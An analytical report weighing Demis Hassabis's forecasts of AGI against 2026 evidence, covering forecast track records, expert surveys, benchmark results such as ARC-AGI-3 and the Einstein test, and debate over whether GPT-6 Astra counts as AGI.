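People have been predicting that human-level AI was imminent since the 1950s, when the field's founders hoped to make major progress in a single summer. Recent forecasts by famous people have often failed too. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed. The misses included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code, and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true.

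Five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site selects the "loudest" ones, which are likely to be the most extreme. Todd compared a wider range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated its pace. Superforecasters underestimated AI the most and experts did somewhat better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimated that advances the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result favors his own view, but he also reports forecasts he got wrong. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

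Under Todd's rule, developments take one to three times as long as company leaders forecast. Nobody has shown that the rule also holds for forecasts measured in years, but if it did, Hassabis's latest forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. AGI could then arrive more than a decade after his 2023 forecast, even if he were no more optimistic than other company leaders.

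### Whether AGI is too vague to forecast

In April 2025 Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, published a 145-page safety paper that called it "plausible" that powerful AI systems would arrive by 2030, though they were "highly uncertain" about timelines. Like Hassabis's "could", "plausible" is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". A Google spokesperson said a strict definition wasn't central to the argument because the safety measures could apply to more than one definition.

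That defence is reasonable for a safety paper, since a company can prepare for dangerous systems without agreeing on a name for them. It doesn't work for a forecast, because a dated forecast needs an event that people can recognise when it happens. Hassabis has a better answer, because his definition has hardly changed over the years. LeCun, however, argued publicly in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human minds are specialised too. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

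Vague definitions explain only part of why forecasters disagree. Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasts still differ widely when people use the same definition and have the same information. Khlaaf's objection matters most when someone has to decide whether the forecast came true, because two people could accept Hassabis's definition and still disagree about whether a particular system met it.

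### Whether Hassabis gains from a short timeline

A company that seems close to AGI can more easily attract investors and researchers. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, placed Hassabis among the chief executives who promote AI with ill-defined terms and arbitrary timetables.

In 2025, Hassabis gave longer timelines than Amodei or Google's co-founder, Sergey Brin. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini model had prompted a "code red" at OpenAI, he still said "5 to 10 years", according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). This is some evidence that he wasn't choosing dates for publicity, since an earlier date would probably have attracted more attention at that point.

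This makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely but doesn't rule out bias. Hassabis could be more cautious than Amodei and still be too optimistic, since both have spent years on the same goal. A reputation for sobriety is also useful to a company. The platform medians are better evidence in his favour, because most of the forecasters don't run AI companies. But they read what the heads of those companies say, so their forecasts are not fully independent.

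FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the prominent forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland lengthened their timelines during 2025 and shortened them again in early 2026. Hassabis did much the same, which suggests he was responding to the same evidence.

### What expert opinion can show

Surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, and they show that Hassabis expected AGI much sooner than most of his field in 2023. They are weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, because researchers' answers to two similar questions differed by more than Hassabis differed from the field. When Grace and colleagues asked when all tasks could be automated, the median answer was 2047, but when they asked about all occupations, which is nearly the same event, it was 2116. The median also depended on how they asked about timing. It was 17 years away for the half of respondents asked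 for the year by which machine intelligence would have a given probability of arriving, and 34 years away for the half asked for its probability by a given year.

The analysts' choices matter as well. Each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so the analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment.

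Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, and short-term predictions are an imperfect substitute. The experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model from Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's date of 2050 is too late. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can disagree by decades about AGI even when they expect similar test scores in the next year.

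Forecasters often disagree about what progress in one area implies for others. Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines after METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that this is evidence only about automating AI research. A system that is superhuman at AI research might still need slow-to-collect data from other kinds of work. If so, Hassabis could be right about how quickly AI research is speeding up and still be years too early about AGI.

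## Whether today's AI systems meet his definition

### All the abilities of the human mind

In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis told his Google colleague James Manyika that he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind because the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. People used brains that evolved for hunting and gathering to invent the scientific method and build jets and telescopes. Hassabis argues that we can't be sure a system is fully general until it can match everything the brain can do.

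This argument about certainty shows that matching the brain would be enough for general intelligence, but not that it is necessary, since a machine could be very general and still lack some human ability. People who use his definition are therefore unlikely to announce AGI too early but might recognise it late.

The "all" in Hassabis's definition includes the abilities of exceptional people. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz's interview with him at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI would have to be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did. Kantrowitz suggested that such a system would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have done these things, and he reserved the word for abilities that no human has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. But no individual has done all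 of them, so a system that met his definition would be more versatile than any person who has ever lived, which is a higher standard than "human-level" suggests.

He also told Kantrowitz that AGI would need physical intelligence, like that of elite athletes, and that robotics was still well short of this. He usually mentions only cognitive abilities. The extra requirement may explain why he put AGI five to ten years away in this interview, although elsewhere at Davos he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade.

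Hassabis says today's systems lack five abilities in particular: continual learning, good memory, long-term planning, consistency and original invention.

### Learning and memory

A language model learns during training, and the numbers that store its knowledge normally stay fixed afterwards. It can use what a user tells it only while that information is in its input. Hassabis told Stebbings that the brain probably solves this problem partly through sleep, when it replays the day's memories and incorporates some of them into its existing knowledge. DeepMind's game-playing programs could add to their knowledge in a similar way, but he told Kantrowitz that nobody had yet managed this with large models in the real world. He considers learning "almost a defining feature" of AGI, so the inability to keep learning after training is probably the most serious gap.

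Hassabis has a closely related complaint about memory. Models keep information in a context window, the text they can take in at once. He calls long windows "a bit brute force" because everything goes into them, while the brain keeps mainly what matters. *A Definition of AGI*, a framework that adapts human intelligence tests to AI, also identifies long-term memory storage as a critical weakness, but the newest model in its published scores is GPT-5, from 2025.

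Newer evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. Hassabis had told Manyika that language models couldn't learn a new game, and early results supported him. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% in March 2026, although people with no prior knowledge had solved every game. The scoring heavily penalises wasted moves, so a model could finish some levels inefficiently and still score close to zero.

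Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, which let it keep only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's software for preserving its reasoning and compressing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with that software, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Hassabis's claim about new games is therefore out of date, at least for games of this kind.

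The difference between the two scores suggests that engineers can work around part of the memory problem without changing the model. Astra learned each game by keeping track of what happened in it, but nothing in the results shows that the experience changed the model itself, so this is not continual learning. An employee can rely on notes too, but she also gets better at her job over the years in ways she could never write down. No public result from late 2026 seems to show an AI system improving like that.

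### Planning and consistency

Hassabis's example of long-term planning is a student who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten. He told Kantrowitz that AI systems can plan over short periods, but that longer plans may require a "world model", an internal model of how the physical world works. He sees early signs of one in DeepMind's video generator Veo, which has learned roughly how liquids and objects behave.

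Astra can carry out long sequences of actions on a computer. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that it scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. This is useful evidence about planning over minutes or hours, but it doesn't show whether Astra could plan over four years. Astra was released in September 2026, so nobody could have watched it pursue a plan for that long, and success in a simulation would show only that it could plan in a simplified world.

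Google's account of its own work also indicates how much AI can do without people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and said that humans remained involved even though AI was automating parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This suggests that the systems are much better at carrying out programming work than at running it alone. However, the figure doesn't show how often people were correcting a model that would otherwise have failed and how often they were only telling it what they wanted.

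In November, Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI helping researchers design, train and debug later AI systems. Neither his account nor the October report describes AI doing the research on its own. Both could be right if the tools help a lot with particular jobs while other steps, such as waiting for computing power, still limit the overall pace.

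Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean that a system shouldn't have surprising holes in its abilities. He calls current models "jagged intelligences" because they can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems but, unlike a human mathematician, can also fail at elementary mathematics when the wording of a question changes slightly.

Models now have fewer gaps in their knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, a collection of difficult questions from many academic disciplines. The best score on the full set was then 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. It used tools, which may account for some of the difference but hardly most of it.

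However, a total score doesn't show whether a model has the weakness Hassabis describes, which is answering incorrectly when a question is reworded. Astra's results are also still uneven. Franzen reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test, much higher than its score on a test of using ordinary software. The two tests have different scales, but few people who can do research mathematics would find office software harder.

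### Original invention and the Einstein test

Hassabis distinguishes between solving a problem and thinking of one worth solving. In January 2025, as quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he said that AI could play Go at world-champion level, but asked whether it could have invented Go. He also told Manyika that AI should be able to invent a game "as elegant as Go". Such a test would be hard to score, since players might need years to find out how deep a new game is.

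His best-known proposal is the Einstein test, in which researchers train an AI only on knowledge from before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it makes the discovery itself. In one version, the AI has knowledge up to 1901 and must discover special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The Asia Business Daily reported another version, from February 2026, in which the AI has knowledge up to 1911 and must discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* places this version in an interview in Bangalore. Hassabis gave Manyika a cut-off of 1910 for general relativity. The choice of theory matters more than the exact year, because by 1910 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, so a system looking for general relativity would start with two of its main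 ingredients.

Hassabis has also given different accounts of what passing the test would mean. In February he said a system that passed would be AGI. But he told Manyika that several such inventions would only make a system a candidate for AGI, and that researchers should then search exhaustively for flaws. The stricter account fits his definition better, because a system could discover general relativity and still be unable to plan a career or learn from experience.

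Nobody seems to have run the test as he describes it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar one, in which an AI would try to rediscover known breakthroughs independently. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) instead uses existing models, rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and asking the models to reconstruct the solutions. This is much cheaper, but the models may have read about the discoveries during training and could recognise them in the puzzles.

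A proper test would be hard to carry out. Researchers would need to train a large model from scratch on old texts, and far fewer of these exist than modern ones, so the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. If it succeeded, it might have learned the answer from a modern footnote in a scanned book. The instructions could also reveal too much. A researcher who asks for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity has already posed the question, and Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part of science.

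The best evidence of invention in 2026 comes from mathematics. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimization problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, slightly less than the share for human results, so AI was doing more than searching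 for exceptions.

Hassabis had used the Riemann hypothesis to explain to Manyika what AI couldn't do. He wanted a system that could come up with a conjecture that meaningful, not just solve a hard problem. Proving the hypothesis wouldn't meet that standard, because Bernhard Riemann thought of it. Hassabis had already told Kantrowitz that it didn't matter how many Erdős problems AI solved, referring to a well-known collection of mathematical puzzles.

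Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument in *LLMs can't jump*. He says that AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly mastering formal proof, but lacks a mechanism for producing new explanations. His example is general relativity, because Einstein had little observational data to go on. The proofs of late 2026 are compatible with his argument, since he expected this kind of progress.

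Still, the line between solving and inventing is less clear than Hassabis makes it. Solving a mathematical problem can require inventing a completely new construction, and Einstein was also working on a known problem, since physicists could see that Newton's theory of gravity conflicted with special relativity. The 2026 proofs show that AI can invent methods good enough to settle questions that had defeated the best mathematicians, which is a large part of what Hassabis was asking for. He can still reasonably say that AI has yet to produce a theory of nature like Einstein's, or a conjecture that mathematicians consider as important as Riemann's.

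### Google DeepMind's framework for measuring AGI

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a more systematic way of measuring progress. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a group that includes Shane Legg, divide human cognition into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation of outputs such as speech and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
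- metacognition, which is knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

Researchers would give an AI system many tasks for each faculty, keep the tasks secret so that it couldn't train on them, and have outsiders check the results. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty, revealing any serious weakness that a single average could hide.

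Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems because they consider existing tests insufficient. They found large gaps in the tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build some of the missing tests.

Even a complete set wouldn't settle whether a system met Hassabis's definition. The framework leaves out creativity as a separate faculty because researchers disagree about how to measure it, though it includes some components of creativity under other headings. It also compares systems with a representative sample of people, so a system could beat 99% of them on everything and still be far from Einstein. Burnell and colleagues accept that such a result would need further scrutiny. Their framework is better suited to what Legg calls minimal AGI, which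 can do what most people can do.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks AGI has arrived. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He presented this as his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. "I think we're there," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Sina reported on 15 September that he had repeated the claim in an interview with the investment firm a16z (*OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代*, 2026).

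Brockman was less definite about what he was claiming. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) relays a report from The New Stack in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Hassabis had made the same complaint in January, when Kantrowitz asked him about Sam Altman's wish that everyone would agree AGI had already gone by. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and said the term had always had a scientific definition.

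OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition without inventing a new kind of art, which gives Brockman a reasonable case. Astra can operate spreadsheets, websites and engineering software without special connections to each program, and it can learn unfamiliar games efficiently.

Nobody has shown that Astra meets Hassabis's definition. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls it "proto-AGI" because the public evidence doesn't establish that it is better than people at most valuable work, can invent in an open-ended way, or matches human ability across the full range of real life. ARC Prize, whose test provided some of the best evidence in Astra's favour, also says it is not claiming that the model is AGI. The test uses games with fixed rules and definite goals, which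 real work often lacks.

| Source | Standard for AGI | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Brockman believes AGI has arrived; Bauschard considers it unproven |
| ARC Prize | Can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Does not claim that Astra is AGI |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57% |
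| Hassabis and Manyika | Has all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind | Hassabis still expected to wait two to three years in October |

Brockman and Hassabis therefore disagree mainly about the standard for AGI, and only partly about what Astra can do. AGI has not arrived by Hassabis's definition, because no system has shown lasting learning from experience or planning over years. Whether it meets the charter's definition is less clear and depends on evidence from workplaces, which test scores can't replace.

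### The prediction about general systems

Hassabis's other prediction in May 2023, that "very capable, very general systems" would exist within a few years, has come true. A single model can now prove theorems, write software, draft a legal contract, lay out a circuit board and fill in a tax return. Astra appeared three years and four months after the prediction, which fits the ordinary meaning of "a few years".

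Hassabis's prediction was vague, but it still required substantial progress beyond the AI of the time, and that progress happened. OpenAI's GPT-4, released two months before he spoke, could already write essays and computer code and answer questions on almost any subject. However, *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 a score of only 27%, less than half of GPT-5's, and Astra is clearly more capable than either. The prediction's success supports his judgment about the general direction of AI, but it doesn't show that he was right about AGI.

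### What capability tests can show about the forecast

Hassabis's 2023 forecast assumed that progress would not slow down. Results from Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3 strongly support that assumption for the abilities those tests measure. Tests can also refute claims about what AI can't do, as Astra's results did for the claim that AI can't learn new games.

Benchmark scores are much less useful for estimating how long the remaining work will take. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to nearly 100% in six months, so a very low score doesn't mean that an ability is many years away. The missing abilities may also be harder to develop than the ones researchers have already tested, so AGI could still be far off even when scores are very high.

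Most of the abilities Hassabis considers missing, such as learning on the job for ten years or inventing a deep game, are much harder to score than a proof. AI could therefore improve rapidly on the available tests while making little progress on these abilities. A good test of continual learning would be more useful for judging his forecast of two to three years than another record in mathematics.
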